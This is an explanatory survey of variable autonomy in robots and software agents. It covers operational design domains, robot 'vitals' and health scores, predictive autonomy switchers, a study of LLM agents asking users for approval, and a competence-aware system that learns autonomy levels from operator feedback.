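Driving standards try to keep automated vehicles out of such situations by specifying beforehand where automation may run. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend a driving system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses a definition from the car industry's standard, under which these conditions can include geography, time of day, weather and other features of the environment, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry, gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only in a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another system may drive only in slow traffic on motorway-style roads, in fair weather and with good lane markings.

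These lists apply mainly to levels 3 and 4 of the car industry's scale, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. At level 5 the domain is unlimited.

According to guidance from the University of York, a manufacturer that lists these conditions commits to a vehicle that drives safely while they hold. When they stop holding, the vehicle must detect this and either hand control back to a human driver or reach a "minimum risk condition", such as stopping at the side of the road. If the manufacturer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, it may have to narrow them.

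The main benefit of defining an operational design domain is predictability. According to ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, the domain determines which scenarios a vehicle may meet and therefore which ones a safety evaluation has to cover. A low-speed shuttle on a fixed urban route needs tests with pedestrians and cyclists. A system for divided motorways in dry weather needs few of those tests, but it has to be tested at high speed. Regulators and passengers can also read the domain's list of conditions and know when to expect automation.

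A list of conditions that determines when a vehicle may drive itself keeps automation switched off in some conditions the vehicle could have managed, such as an empty road five minutes after sunset, because nobody has shown that it is safe there. The list can also allow automation in conditions that nobody considered when writing it. If it mentions rain and darkness but not low sun on a wet road, the vehicle may continue at full autonomy while glare dazzles its cameras. A rule that limits automation to dry conditions is also of little use if the vehicle can't detect a wet road.

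A system that leaves its operational design domain always reduces its autonomy or stops. This suits a car with a driver on board, but it suits a remotely supervised robot less well, because the robot may have left its domain by losing contact with its supervisor. The delivery robot's domain would have to specify whether a working radio is required for all driving or only for crossing roads.

### A robot team in a wet quarry

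*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports on one operator supervising several robots outdoors. The system has three levels of autonomy. At mission level, the robots choose their own objectives from a shared list of locations to explore or measure. At task level, a person tells a robot what to do and the robot does it by itself. At driver level, a person steers the robot. The operator can change the level of one robot or the whole team, and a robot also suspends its mission-level autonomy when it needs a person to pick the exact spot for a measurement.

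The team tested the system in February in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon, on an area of about 60 by 40 metres. Snow and wet soil made the robots slip and sink. Water damaged one of the five robots, a scout, before the final 40-minute mission, which went ahead with the other four. Only that scout could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark them by hand.

The slippery ground affected what the robots chose to do more than it affected their level of autonomy. After seeing robots slip on earlier days, the team gave the wheeled robot, Husky, a high penalty for long drives. At mission level, Husky then favoured measurements close to where it already stood, and it needed manual control for only 4.3% of the mission. The operator handled other terrain risks by not sending several robots into the same dangerous zone. Switches to manual control had other causes. One robot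 spent 17.0% of the mission under manual control because of a software and network fault, and another spent 12.4%, mainly because its instruments needed precise positioning.

The robots succeeded at 14 of 17 measurements (82%), and Oberacker and colleagues report an "autonomy ratio" of 86%. This ratio compares the time robots spent carrying out or planning objectives with the time the operator spent driving or repairing them. It therefore counts planning as autonomous work. Planning took up 38% of robot time, partly because Husky's software mislabelled some of its working time as planning. The operator was busy for 78.2% of the mission: 31.4% driving robots, 27.3% monitoring and 19.5% troubleshooting. A team can therefore score high on this measure and still leave its operator little spare time. The researchers did not run the same mission with fixed autonomy levels, so the figures don't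 show how much the ability to change levels helped.

Losing the link can also limit a robot's autonomy rather than call for more of it, as in MOSAIC. Its robots must claim each objective from a central list at mission control so that no two pursue the same one. The highest level of autonomy therefore depends on the radio link, and Oberacker and colleagues leave mission-level operation during longer blackouts to future work.

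### The surroundings of a software agent

A software agent's environment consists of the data it can read, the systems it can change and the people its actions affect. It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. If an agent saves a badly worded message as a draft, its user can delete it. If the agent sends the message to a colleague, the user can apologise, but the colleague will still have read it. There is therefore much more reason to require approval for sending than for drafting, even though the agent writes equally well in both cases.

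Some agents decide when to consult their users by following lists that resemble an operational design domain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention two such agents in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. AirGapAgent consults its user when somebody requests information outside an approved set, and OpenAI's Operator does so in certain high-stakes domains that its developers defined in advance.

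Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that judges each message instead. They recruited people in the United States online and kept 450 valid responses. Each participant supplied real personal information, including facts that they did not want the other people in the conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a text chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family holiday, with two simulated colleagues or relatives. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three levels of autonomy:

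- **No autonomy:** the agent wrote each message and waited for approval or edits.
- **Risk-contingent autonomy:** the agent sent messages by itself, but held back a message and asked for approval when a detector found sensitive information in it.
- **Full autonomy:** the agent sent everything, and the participant could only watch.

They also varied what the agent knew. The agent had all the participant's information, only what the participant had not marked as sensitive, or none. This made nine groups of about 50 people.

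Participants with the risk-contingent agent reported less concern about privacy (by an estimated 0.79 points on the survey's scale) and more trust (by 0.49 points) than those who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer chances to intervene. Concern and trust did not differ significantly between full autonomy and no autonomy. Giving the agent access to sensitive information raised concern and lowered trust at every level of autonomy, but less so with the risk-contingent agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and shift responsibility onto them, whereas a request at a risky moment gives them a meaningful decision to make. The warnings alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because the detector and its warnings were the same in all conditions.

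The evidence that people also oversaw the agent better is weaker. Of the participants with the risk-contingent agent, 68% correctly recognised that it had disclosed sensitive information, compared with 62% of those whose agent had no autonomy and 58% of those whose agent had full autonomy. These rates average to the paper's 62.7% for everyone whose agent had full access to their information, which implies groups of about 50. The advantage over no autonomy would then be three people, which could easily be chance.

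The detector's mistakes matter more for this agent than for one that always asks, because the agent sends any leak that the detector misses. The detector in the study ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Human reviewers checked all 2,250 messages and found that it had raised only 3 false alarms but missed 61 of the messages that contained sensitive information, about one in six. Participants who experienced a missed warning generally reported lower trust. On the same messages, a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, missed only about 4% of the leaks, but about a tenth of its warnings were false.

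## How does a robot measure its current state?

A robot on dry, familiar ground with a good radio link can still be in trouble if a wheel has jammed or its laser scanner is failing. Software can look for such problems by testing for a discrete failure, such as a sensor that no longer gives sensible readings, or by monitoring the robot's performance for a gradual decline.

### Detecting a failure

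A robot can detect a failed sensor by comparing it with another that measures the same thing. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Chiou and Stolkin, 2021) describes how Mendoza and co-workers did this on robots called CoBots. Their software makes separate estimates of the robot's position from its wheel encoders (which count wheel turns), laser range finders and infrared scanners, and treats a mismatch as a sign of a fault. The comparison can be quick, but a mismatch doesn't show which sensor is wrong. It can also occur when neither sensor is broken. If the wheels spin in mud, for example, the encoders correctly count the turns and the laser correctly detects that the robot hasn't moved.

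The robots in *An Addendum to NeBula* use several methods at once to estimate their own motion, based on lasers, cameras, radar, wheels and other sensors. Software tests the quality of each estimate, restarts any method that malfunctions and combines the estimates from the rest. The methods rarely all fail together, but this approach works only if they have different weaknesses. Thick dust, for example, can spoil a laser scan and a camera image at the same time. When a restart succeeds, the robot has repaired itself, so its level of autonomy need not change.

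The CoBots also compare how long a task takes with how long it should take. This can catch failures that no sensor check covers, but it does so slowly. If a ten-minute delivery goes wrong after one minute, the robot will not report a fault for another nine minutes.

### Monitoring for a gradual decline

Performance monitoring compares what the robot has done in the last few seconds with what it should have done. Valero and co-workers used the robot's average speed over 4 and 15 seconds, its displacement over the last 2 seconds and the area it had explored. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a switcher that also relies on a running measure of task performance. Measuring over fifteen seconds instead of two keeps the software from treating a brief pause as trouble, but the software then takes longer to notice a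 robot that is really stuck.

In 2021, Ramesh and colleagues proposed combining several such measures, much as hospitals combine pulse, temperature and blood pressure to judge how ill a patient is. They called the measures "robot vitals" and the combined score "robot health". Their first list had five vitals:

- **Signal strength:** how fast the laser scanner's signal is changing relative to its noise. Despite the name, this vital does not measure the radio link.
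- **Velocity error:** the gap between the robot's velocity and the velocity that an expert navigation planner would expect in ideal conditions, averaged over recent readings.
- **Area coverage:** how fast the robot is getting away from its start or its last waypoint.
- **Acceleration:** a sudden drop is normal on a bend, but in a straight passage it may mean that debris is blocking the way.
- **Localisation error:** the gap between the robot's position according to its wheels and its position according to its laser map.

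A formula turns each vital into a probability of failure. For the velocity error $v$, it is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1000(v - 0.0685)}}$$

In earlier experiments the error was at most about 0.01 when the robot was doing well and often about 0.07 when it was in difficulty. The curve rises so steeply between these values that it is practically a threshold. An error of 0.065 gives a probability of 0.03, and an error of 0.072 gives 0.97, so a little measurement noise near the threshold could turn the alarm on and off.

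### From vitals to health

The velocity error is available only if the robot has an expert planner to compare itself with. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in a fuller paper also called *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, replaced most of the list with vitals that don't need one. They call a robot "suffering" if its performance has degraded so far that it is likely to work badly or break down, and they give a probability of suffering for each vital:

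1. **Progress towards the goal.** The software compares recent changes in the distance to the goal with a steady approach, which gives a similarity $m$ between −1 and 1. The probability is $1/(1 + e^{6m + 0.9})$, or 0.06 at a similarity of 0.3 and 0.71 at −0.3.
2. **Jerk.** A sudden change in vertical acceleration, $j$, may mean that the robot is about to topple. The probability is $1 - \frac{1}{0.4\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-0.5 j^2/0.9^2}$.
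3. **Localisation error.** If the gap between two estimates of position has kept changing for $t$ seconds, the probability is $0.2t$, up to a maximum of 1 after five seconds.
4. **Velocity.** Here $t$ is the number of seconds for which the robot has been almost stationary (0.01 metres a second or less) or has reached or exceeded its top speed of 1 metre a second. The probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5(t - 2.5)})$, which is 0.68 after three seconds and 0.98 after five.
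5. **Laser noise.** This uses the S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues later adopted for their noise score.

Ramesh and colleagues chose the constants from preliminary trials, and a smaller robot that topples more easily would need different ones. The constants for jerk look like a mistake. The researchers want a probability near 1 when jerk reaches 0.5, but their published formula gives only 0.15.

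The third and fourth vitals have a built-in delay because a healthy robot often stands still for up to three or four seconds, so an alarm after one second would usually be false. The delay does little harm if the robot has stopped, but a robot with failed brakes could travel more than three metres before the velocity vital reached 0.68.

To combine the $n$ vitals, the software gives them equal weight, which amounts to averaging them:

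$$P_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{v} P(\text{suffering} \mid v)$$

Health is then a sum over the time steps in a period:

$$H = \sum_t P_t \log P_t$$

The 2022 formula gives the negative of a quantity based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A robot with no sign of trouble scores close to 0, and lower scores are meant to indicate worse health. However, $P \log P$ falls only until $P$ reaches about 0.37, then rises again and returns to 0 when $P$ is 1. A robot whose vitals all indicated certain trouble would therefore get the same score as one in perfect condition, and the formula ranks robots correctly only while the average stays below about 0.37. The 2021 version had the opposite sign, so it gave a low score to a robot with almost no chance of failing.

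### Tests under adverse conditions

Ramesh and colleagues tested their 2022 formulas on a wheeled Husky robot driving itself from one point to another. In simulation, it made 15 runs in each of ten conditions: a clear course, three amounts of uneven ground, three strengths of laser noise, and three combinations of the two. Runs on the clear course averaged 40 seconds, with a mean health of −0.7. With both noise and uneven ground, average health ranged from −1.22 to −1.48. Across the runs, those with lower health tended to take longer (a rank correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be perfect).

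The researchers then ran a real Husky 14 times in each of three conditions: obstacles alone, obstacles and a loose tile covered in high-friction rubber, and both of these with a five-second burst of laser noise. This robot had no sensor for jerk, so the software used the other four vitals. The correlation was weaker but still strong, at −0.77. The robot failed to finish 5 of the 42 runs, and its health fell below −1.4 when it failed or was briefly stuck. Ramesh and colleagues therefore suggest that a simple threshold could start a recovery routine or call the operator.

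The correlations are less impressive than they look. They are partly built in, because a robot that stops or does not approach its goal loses health and also takes longer to arrive. They also concern averages over whole runs, whereas a control switcher has to act on the health score at a particular moment. Its designers need to know how often health falls when nothing is wrong, but Ramesh and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. Their graphs show a likely false alarm in the runs with obstacles alone, where health dipped between 20 and 30 seconds, when the robot had merely slowed down to plan a way round.

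Showing health to operators gave more evidence of this problem. Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, rescaled health to run from 0 to 1 and displayed it as a video-game-style bar, green above 0.7, amber from 0.5 to 0.7 and red below that. Eight people each drove a simulated Husky with and without the bar, while also comparing shapes, as in Ruan and colleagues' study. When the robot was unhealthy (below 0.7), they drove it manually 65% of the time with the bar and 45% without it. They finished no faster with the bar, and their accuracy on the shapes fell from 95% to 90%, perhaps because they had one more thing to watch.

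Three of the eight felt the colours sometimes did not match the robot's state. The robot was also rated unhealthy 62% of the time with the bar and 78% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The course was full of hazards, so some of these ratings reflected real problems. Even so, a switcher that requested the operator's help whenever health was below 0.7 would have requested it for most of the run.

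### Choosing a level by predicting health

Vitals detect trouble only after it has begun. Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots*, designed software that predicts the robot's health under different divisions of control and picks the best. It blends the commands of the robot and the person:

$$u = \alpha\, u_{\text{robot}} + (1 - \alpha)\, u_{\text{person}}$$

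The person drives at $\alpha = 0$, and the robot drives at $\alpha = 1$. The software simulates the next five seconds, chooses the $\alpha$ with the highest predicted health, applies it for a quarter of a second and then repeats. It measures health by adding up $1 - P$ over time rather than $P \log P$. This removes the earlier flaw, because health now always falls as $P$, the probability of suffering, rises.

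Braun and colleagues built two versions. One adjusts the *level* of automation, so it only has to compare simulations of full manual control and full autonomy. The other adjusts the *degree*, which can be any value in between, so it has to search for the best one. They show mathematically that intermediate values are not always useful. If the person and the robot would give the same command, $\alpha$ makes no difference. If health depends linearly on $\alpha$, the best value is always 0 or 1, and the person and the robot should trade control rather than share it.

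The researchers tried both versions on one simulated course, using three of the vitals (progress, jerk and laser noise). In one area, severe laser noise cut the robot's speed to 20% of normal. In another, the person was distracted and slowed to 20%, while milder noise held the robot to 60%. A third area had uneven ground that only the person knew about. In a fourth, the robot's controller malfunctioned. Both versions reached the goal, avoided the uneven ground and gave more control to whichever driver was less impaired. Neither driver alone would have kept predicted health as high, and the version with intermediate degrees sometimes did better than either extreme.

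This was a proof of concept under very favourable conditions. The simulated person was a simple mathematical model, which the software also used for its predictions, and the software had information about the uneven ground in advance. The measure of success was the same health score the software was designed to maximise.

Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tested a simpler predictive switcher with people and a simulated Husky. They divided the route into areas by hazard and stored the average health from earlier simulations for every combination of hazard and level of autonomy. On entering an area, the switcher looked up these averages and chose the level with the higher average. Fourteen participants with usable data drove the course with this switcher and with Chiou and colleagues' switcher, which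 reacts after performance has fallen, and could override either one.

| Average per run | Reactive switcher | Predictive switcher | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 171 s | 178 s | 0.246 |
| Robot health | 3.51 | 3.59 | 0.549 |
| Share of time under manual control | 36% | 45% | 0.016 |
| Conflicts that the experimenter counted | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0.001 |
| Response time on a second task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s | 0.026 |

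A conflict was a change of level that the participant reversed within two seconds. The predictive switcher caused about a third as many conflicts, and nine of the fourteen participants preferred it. But it did not significantly improve health, which it was meant to maximise, and it slowed people down on their other task, probably because they spent more time driving.

The comparison also favoured the predictive switcher because the researchers had hard-coded which hazards were in which area, while the reactive switcher had to discover them by encountering them. The drop in conflicts may therefore come from this advance information about the course rather than from using health as the criterion. One participant preferred the reactive switcher because its mistakes were silly and easy to spot, and a cleverer system's mistakes might be harder to detect.

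### One slow robot, three explanations

Suppose the delivery robot should be moving at walking pace but has covered less than a centimetre a second for the last five seconds. Its wheels may be spinning in mud, its motors may have lost power, or it may be creeping past a pram. If the ride is smooth and the laser signal is clean, the 2022 formulas give these values:

| | Spinning in mud | Motors dead | Creeping past a pram |
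|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (at a similarity of −0.3) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Jerk | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Localisation error | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Velocity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Laser noise | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average, $P$ | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Health per time step, $P \log P$ | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

The vitals don't distinguish the dead-motor case from the pram case. The localisation error sets the mud case apart, but the health score hides this difference and even rates the robot in the mud as slightly healthier than the others because its average is above 0.37. Braun and colleagues' formula would correctly rank the mud case last but still give the other two the same score.

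Comparing three speeds distinguishes these cases: the speed the navigation software commands, the speed of the wheels, and the speed of the body, which the robot can estimate with a camera. In the mud, the commanded speed and wheel speed are normal, but the body hardly moves. With dead motors, the commanded speed is normal, but neither the wheels nor the body moves. Beside the pram, all three speeds are low because the navigation software has slowed the robot down.

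Some cases need further checks. A robot wedged against a kerb may also have stationary wheels, but its motors draw a heavy current as they push, while unpowered motors draw almost none. A robot may also slow for an obstacle that does not exist. Ramesh and colleagues note that on uneven terrain a laser scanner can register the ground as an obstacle. All three speeds would then be low, as they are beside the pram, and the robot would need a camera image or a check by the operator to find the error.

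Each case needs a different response. If the robot is stuck in mud, switching to level 0 makes sense because an operator may be able to steer it out. Level 0 doesn't help if the motors are dead, because the operator's commands go to the same motors, so somebody has to collect the robot. When the robot is beside the pram, it should carry on at its present level. The 2021 paper assumes that a timely change of level can repair any loss of performance it covers, so a switcher built on that assumption would call the operator in all three cases.

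### State and capability

The 2022 paper defines health as an estimate of the robot's ability to carry out its tasks without impairment. But its formulas only use symptoms from the last few seconds, so they measure the robot's state rather than its capability. For example, a robot waiting to cross a flooded road may have perfect vitals but no chance of reaching the other side, while a robot with a weak motor may still manage the last ten metres of flat pavement.

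Capability also depends on who is driving, but the vitals only measure how well the robot is doing at its current level of autonomy. In the study of the predictive switcher, average health was 3.28 under manual control and 3.79 under autonomy. The switcher gave people control in areas where it predicted autonomy would do badly, so the lower manual average doesn't show that people drove worse than the robot would have.

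The same limitation makes it hard to decide when to hand control back. When an operator takes over and makes good progress, the progress and velocity vitals improve, but they now reflect the operator's driving. Laser noise is more informative because it depends little on who is steering. To judge whether the robot could drive itself again, the switcher needs an estimate of how autonomy would perform in the same place. The predictive switcher's stored averages are a crude estimate of this, with one number for each type of hazard at each level.

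## How does an agent learn what it is capable of in each situation?

A delivery robot without an arm can't open a heavy door, even if its motors work well, but it can go through an automatic one. Its capability depends on the task and the moment as well as on the robot itself, so the software has to estimate that capability separately for each situation.

### Capability depends on the task and the moment

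*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) argues that autonomy is relational, because an agent is always autonomous *from* something, such as its environment or another agent. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) extends this relation to include a goal and a resource that the goal requires. An agent that has the resource is autonomous for that goal, and one that lacks it depends on whoever can supply it. The paper adds that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by providing new resources. For example, a delivery robot that joins a fleet has to follow the fleet's traffic rules but can use the other robots' reports of closed paths.

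This dependence can change over time. Enoiu and Frasheri (2018), in *Test Agents*, summarise a version of Castelfranchi's 2000 account, in which agent A is not autonomous from agent B with respect to a task if A lacks the means to do it and depends on B for them. A may be able to do the task alone now but not later, for instance because it is running out of a resource. Both agents therefore have to keep reassessing the situation, A to decide whether it needs help and B to decide whether to give it. For example, a delivery robot can take the long way round a locked gate when its battery is full, but it needs somebody to open the gate when the battery is nearly empty.

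An agent's capability can also change because its task becomes harder, even if the agent itself stays the same. Enoiu and Frasheri propose turning software tests into agents that can ask each other for help. In one of their examples, a test agent's goal is to exercise every branch of a function. After a programmer changes the code, the agent can no longer reach all the branches, so it asks two others for help. One declines because the request is unrelated to its own purpose, and the other takes on the work. Enoiu and Frasheri had not yet built such agents.

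Goodrich and colleagues observe that many definitions of autonomy pair a robot's capability with its reliance on a human partner. Castelfranchi's account links the two closely, since an agent relies on others for what it lacks the means to do. But a robot may also rely on a person for something it could do alone, because someone has decided it must ask.

### What an agent can, may and must do

Bradshaw and co-workers distinguish what an agent can, may and must do from what others expect of it. The delivery robot, for example, might be able to cross quiet roads alone but have permission to do so only after approval. It might also have a duty to give way to ambulances, and an operator who believes it can cope with snow.

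Mismatches between what a robot can do, is permitted to do, must do and is expected to do call for different remedies. If the robot can cross a road safely but isn't permitted to, the operator wastes time on approvals, and the remedy is to extend its permission. If it is permitted to cross but can't do so safely, the designers should withdraw the permission or improve the robot. If it must give way to ambulances but can't detect a siren, changing its permissions won't help, because the duty remains. If the operator wrongly believes that the robot can cope with snow, the operator needs better information or training.

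An operator who expects a robot to fail will step in earlier than one who expects it to succeed. The record of interventions that the robot learns from therefore reflects the operator's beliefs as well as the robot's ability.

### The competence-aware system

Basich and colleagues designed their competence-aware system to learn from such interventions. They note that a system's competence is hard to establish before it is deployed. Cautious designers make it ask for help it doesn't need, but tests can also lead designers to overestimate what it can do. The competence-aware system therefore starts with limits set by its designers and revises them with experience. It combines three models.

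The **domain model** is a Markov decision process that covers the robot and its surroundings but not the operator.

The **autonomy model** contains the levels of autonomy, the cost of using each one, and an *autonomy profile*, which lists the levels that the robot may use for each action in each state. In symbols, the profile is a function $\kappa(s,a)$ whose value is a set of levels. For the delivery robot, it might contain these entries:

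| State and action | Levels allowed |
|---|---|
| On an empty footpath, drive on | 3 |
| At a quiet road, cross | 0, 1, 2 |
| At a busy road, cross | 0, 1 |

Some limits in the profile are permanent, for technical, legal or ethical reasons, and designers can enforce them through written rules that the software checks. Others are temporary precautions. The planner searches for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those the profile allows.

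The **human feedback model** covers the operator's possible responses, the probability of each response, the burden that helping places on the operator, and where the robot is likely to end up if the operator takes over. The robot starts without the response probabilities or the results of a takeover, so it has to estimate them from experience.

The total cost of an action combines its ordinary cost, such as travel time, with the cost of the autonomy level and the cost to the operator. The last two can depend on both the robot's previous level and its next one, so the designers can include a penalty for interrupting an operator who was doing something else.

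### What can happen at each level

The level of autonomy affects the probable outcome of an action as well as its cost. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that the robot gets from state $s$ to state $s'$ when it carries out action $a$ by itself, and $\tau(s,a,s')$ the probability that it gets there when a person takes control. Basich and colleagues use this rule:

$$\bar T = \begin{cases} \tau(s,a,s') & \text{level 0} \\ p_{\text{approve}}\,T(s,a,s') + p_{\text{refuse}}\,[s'=s] & \text{level 1} \\ p_{\text{silent}}\,T(s,a,s') + p_{\text{override}}\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{level 2} \\ T(s,a,s') & \text{level 3} \end{cases}$$

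The bracket $[s'=s]$ equals 1 if the robot stays where it was and 0 otherwise. Suppose the delivery robot gets across a certain road 90% of the time by itself and 99% of the time with a person driving. The operator approves 80% of requests and overrides 30% of supervised crossings. The chances of getting across at the first attempt are then:

- **Level 0:** 99%, the person's success rate.
- **Level 1:** 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. In another 20% of attempts the operator refuses and the robot is still at the kerb, where it can ask again.
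- **Level 2:** 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 93%.
- **Level 3:** 90%, the robot's own success rate.

The rule for level 2 undervalues a good supervisor. It assumes that the operator is as likely to override a crossing that would have succeeded as one that would have failed, so the robot still fails in a tenth of the crossings that the operator leaves alone. A good supervisor steps in when a crossing is going wrong. If the 30% of overrides included every crossing that would have failed, the robot would succeed in all the others, and the overall success rate would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.99, or 99.7%.

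At level 3, the rule doesn't use the operator's responses. The planner relies on the domain model. If that model omits collisions, crossing unsupervised will look both efficient and safe, and only the autonomy profile will keep the robot from choosing it.

### Learning from approvals, refusals and overrides

After each action, the robot records the operator's response and updates its estimates. The simplest estimate is a frequency. If the operator has approved 40 of 50 requests to cross in heavy traffic, the estimated probability of approval is 80%. The robot can also generalise from one situation to similar ones. This feedback comes from help the operator already gives, so the operator doesn't have to give separate lessons.

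However, an agent has to try a level to learn about it, because each level produces different feedback. Approvals and refusals occur only at level 1, and overrides only at level 2. A robot that always asks before it crosses will never learn how often its operator would override it, and may keep asking for years at a road where supervision would take less of the operator's effort.

Learning software commonly explores by occasionally trying a random action, which is unacceptable for a robot beside a busy road. Basich and colleagues instead propose *gated exploration*, in which the robot must ask a person to add a level to its profile before trying it. Unlike approval at level 1, which covers one crossing, this change lets the robot use the new level whenever the same situation arises.

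The robot considers only the levels next to its present one, and it favours those that it expects to cost less. If $q(l)$ is the expected total cost of acting at level $l$, the chance of exploring a neighbouring level $l'$ is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-q(l')}}{\sum_{l''} e^{-q(l'')}}$$

where the sum covers all the neighbours. Suppose the robot is at level 1 and expects a cost of 5 at level 0 and 3 at level 2. When it explores, it will pick level 2 about 88% of the time.

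The designers still have to choose the initial profile. If they allow only one level per situation, planning is easy, but the robot may never reach the best level. If they allow every level, the best one is available from the start, but learning is slower and the robot may act unsupervised where it shouldn't. Basich and colleagues recommend strict limits where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser ones elsewhere.

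### A worked example at two roads

Suppose the delivery robot may cross at level 1 or level 2, and the only cost is the operator's effort. Watching a crossing costs 1, taking over costs a further 10, and answering a request for approval costs 3. The operator approves every request, if necessary after waiting for a gap in the traffic. If the probability of an override is $p$, then

$$\text{cost of supervision} = 1 + 10p, \qquad \text{cost of asking first} = 3$$

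| | Empty road | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an override | 2% | 30% |
| Expected cost of supervision (level 2) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Cost of asking first (level 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Cheaper level | 2 | 1 |

The two options are equally good when $1 + 10p = 3$, so the break-even override rate is 20%. The robot should cross under supervision where the rate is lower and ask first where it is higher. Traffic affects the decision only through this rate. A quiet road with a blind bend might have the same rate as the busy road, and the robot should then ask there too.

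If the operator refused a fraction $r$ of requests and the robot asked again after each refusal, it would make $1/(1-r)$ requests on average, raising the average cost of asking from 3 to $3/(1-r)$. With one refusal in four, the cost would be 4, no lower than the cost of supervision on the busy road.

The example also brings out a difference between two accounts of competence that Basich and colleagues give. Informally, they describe it as the highest level that a system can handle without overrides. Their formal definition is the level with the lowest expected cost, if the system knew exactly how the person would respond:

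$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q(s,a,l)$$

They expect an agent's competence usually to be the highest level the person allows, but not always, because a higher level may bring more interventions. On the busy road, for example, the operator allows level 2, but the robot's competence under the formal definition is level 1.

The robot has to learn the override rate before it can use the formula, and a few crossings are not enough. Three overrides in ten crossings give an estimated rate of 30%, which favours asking. But a road with a true rate of 15%, where supervision is the better choice, would produce at least three overrides in ten crossings about 18% of the time. Thirty overrides in a hundred crossings are much better evidence, because the true rate then probably lies between about 21% and 39%, just above the break-even point. While the robot explores, each trial of supervision on the busy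 road loses an average of 1 compared with asking, while each trial on the empty road saves 1.8.

### When the robot is sure to find the best level

Basich and colleagues prove that their system will eventually choose the least-cost level for its actions in every state, a condition they call *level-optimality*. The proof depends on several assumptions:

1. The operator is consistent, and would rarely give different answers to the same request.
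2. The probabilities of the operator's responses are fixed and depend only on the present situation.
3. The robot keeps encountering every combination of state, action and level, so that none lacks data.
4. Its estimates of the operator's responses converge on the true probabilities.
5. The operator is willing to allow the best level and every level on some path to it from the initial profile.

As the estimates approach the true probabilities, further feedback becomes less likely to change the best choice, until the expected value of more feedback is zero. The robot can then work out which level is best. It eventually reaches that level because gated exploration always leaves some chance of trying a neighbouring level, and the operator will allow each level along the path.

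The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption. That assumption is reasonable if the robot uses simple frequencies and the first three assumptions hold, but otherwise it is close to assuming that the learning succeeds. The theorem also gives no time limit, so a delivery company can't use it to predict whether good decisions will take a month or a decade.

The fifth assumption can fail even with a cooperative operator. In the driving simulation, the car could initially use levels 0 and 2 in the oncoming lane but not level 1, because waiting there for approval was too dangerous. If it had started with only level 0 and could move only one level at a time, it could not have reached level 2.

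The first assumption is harder to satisfy than it seems, because a consistent operator can look inconsistent to the robot. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them, and that can't tell the two kinds apart. Its operator correctly approves only the push doors. If half the doors are of each kind, the operator seems to the robot to approve a random half of them. The robot will still settle on a level of autonomy, perhaps manual control, but it has to use that level for every door. More feedback would only make its estimate of the 50% approval rate more precise. The designers would have to give the robot a way to recognise the type of door. Basich and colleagues leave it to future work to use feedback to find such missing features.

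They also acknowledge that an operator's responses are unlikely to be fixed from the start, since people learn about a robot by watching it. They argue that the responses will settle in time, provided the robot's underlying abilities stay the same. Training operators and publishing criteria for when to approve or override could speed this up. The model includes only one operator with settled habits, though later work extends it to several operators whose condition changes.

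### The delivery and driving experiments

The campus delivery robot in the first two experiments encountered crossings and doors. Crossings had no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic. Visibility also varied between crossings, but the robot's model left it out. Doors were blue, green or red, and the meaning of the colours differed between buildings. The robot could see the colours but had to learn from feedback which doors it was allowed to open. It started with autonomy levels 0 and 1 at crossings and doors, and could use level 3 everywhere else.

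In the first experiment, the robot made the same trip again and again. The way it divided its actions between the levels changed as follows:

| Level of autonomy | First trip | Trip 25 | Trip 100 | Trip 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| 1, after approval | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2, under supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3, unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

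On the first trip, the robot asked for approval for nearly half its actions. By trip 25 it performed half its actions under supervision, and by trip 150 it left one action in eight to a person and did the rest alone. The expected cost of a trip rose at first and then fell steadily. The robot stopped using approval and supervision because they were not worth their cost on this task, but Basich and colleagues don't expect the same result in every setting.

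By trip 150, after about 275 responses from the operator, the robot chose the best level in almost all the states its policy could lead to. Across all states, the share in which it chose the best level stayed at about 90%, because the robot had settled on a good route and stopped visiting most other states. This violates the theorem's third assumption and means a road closure could send the robot into places where its profile was still poor.

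In the second experiment, the start and destination changed at random. The robot chose the best level in about 95% of all states by trip 150 and in nearly 100% by trip 450, with about 375 responses in total. So varying the trips slowed learning along any one route but made it more complete across the campus, and it required only about 100 more responses.

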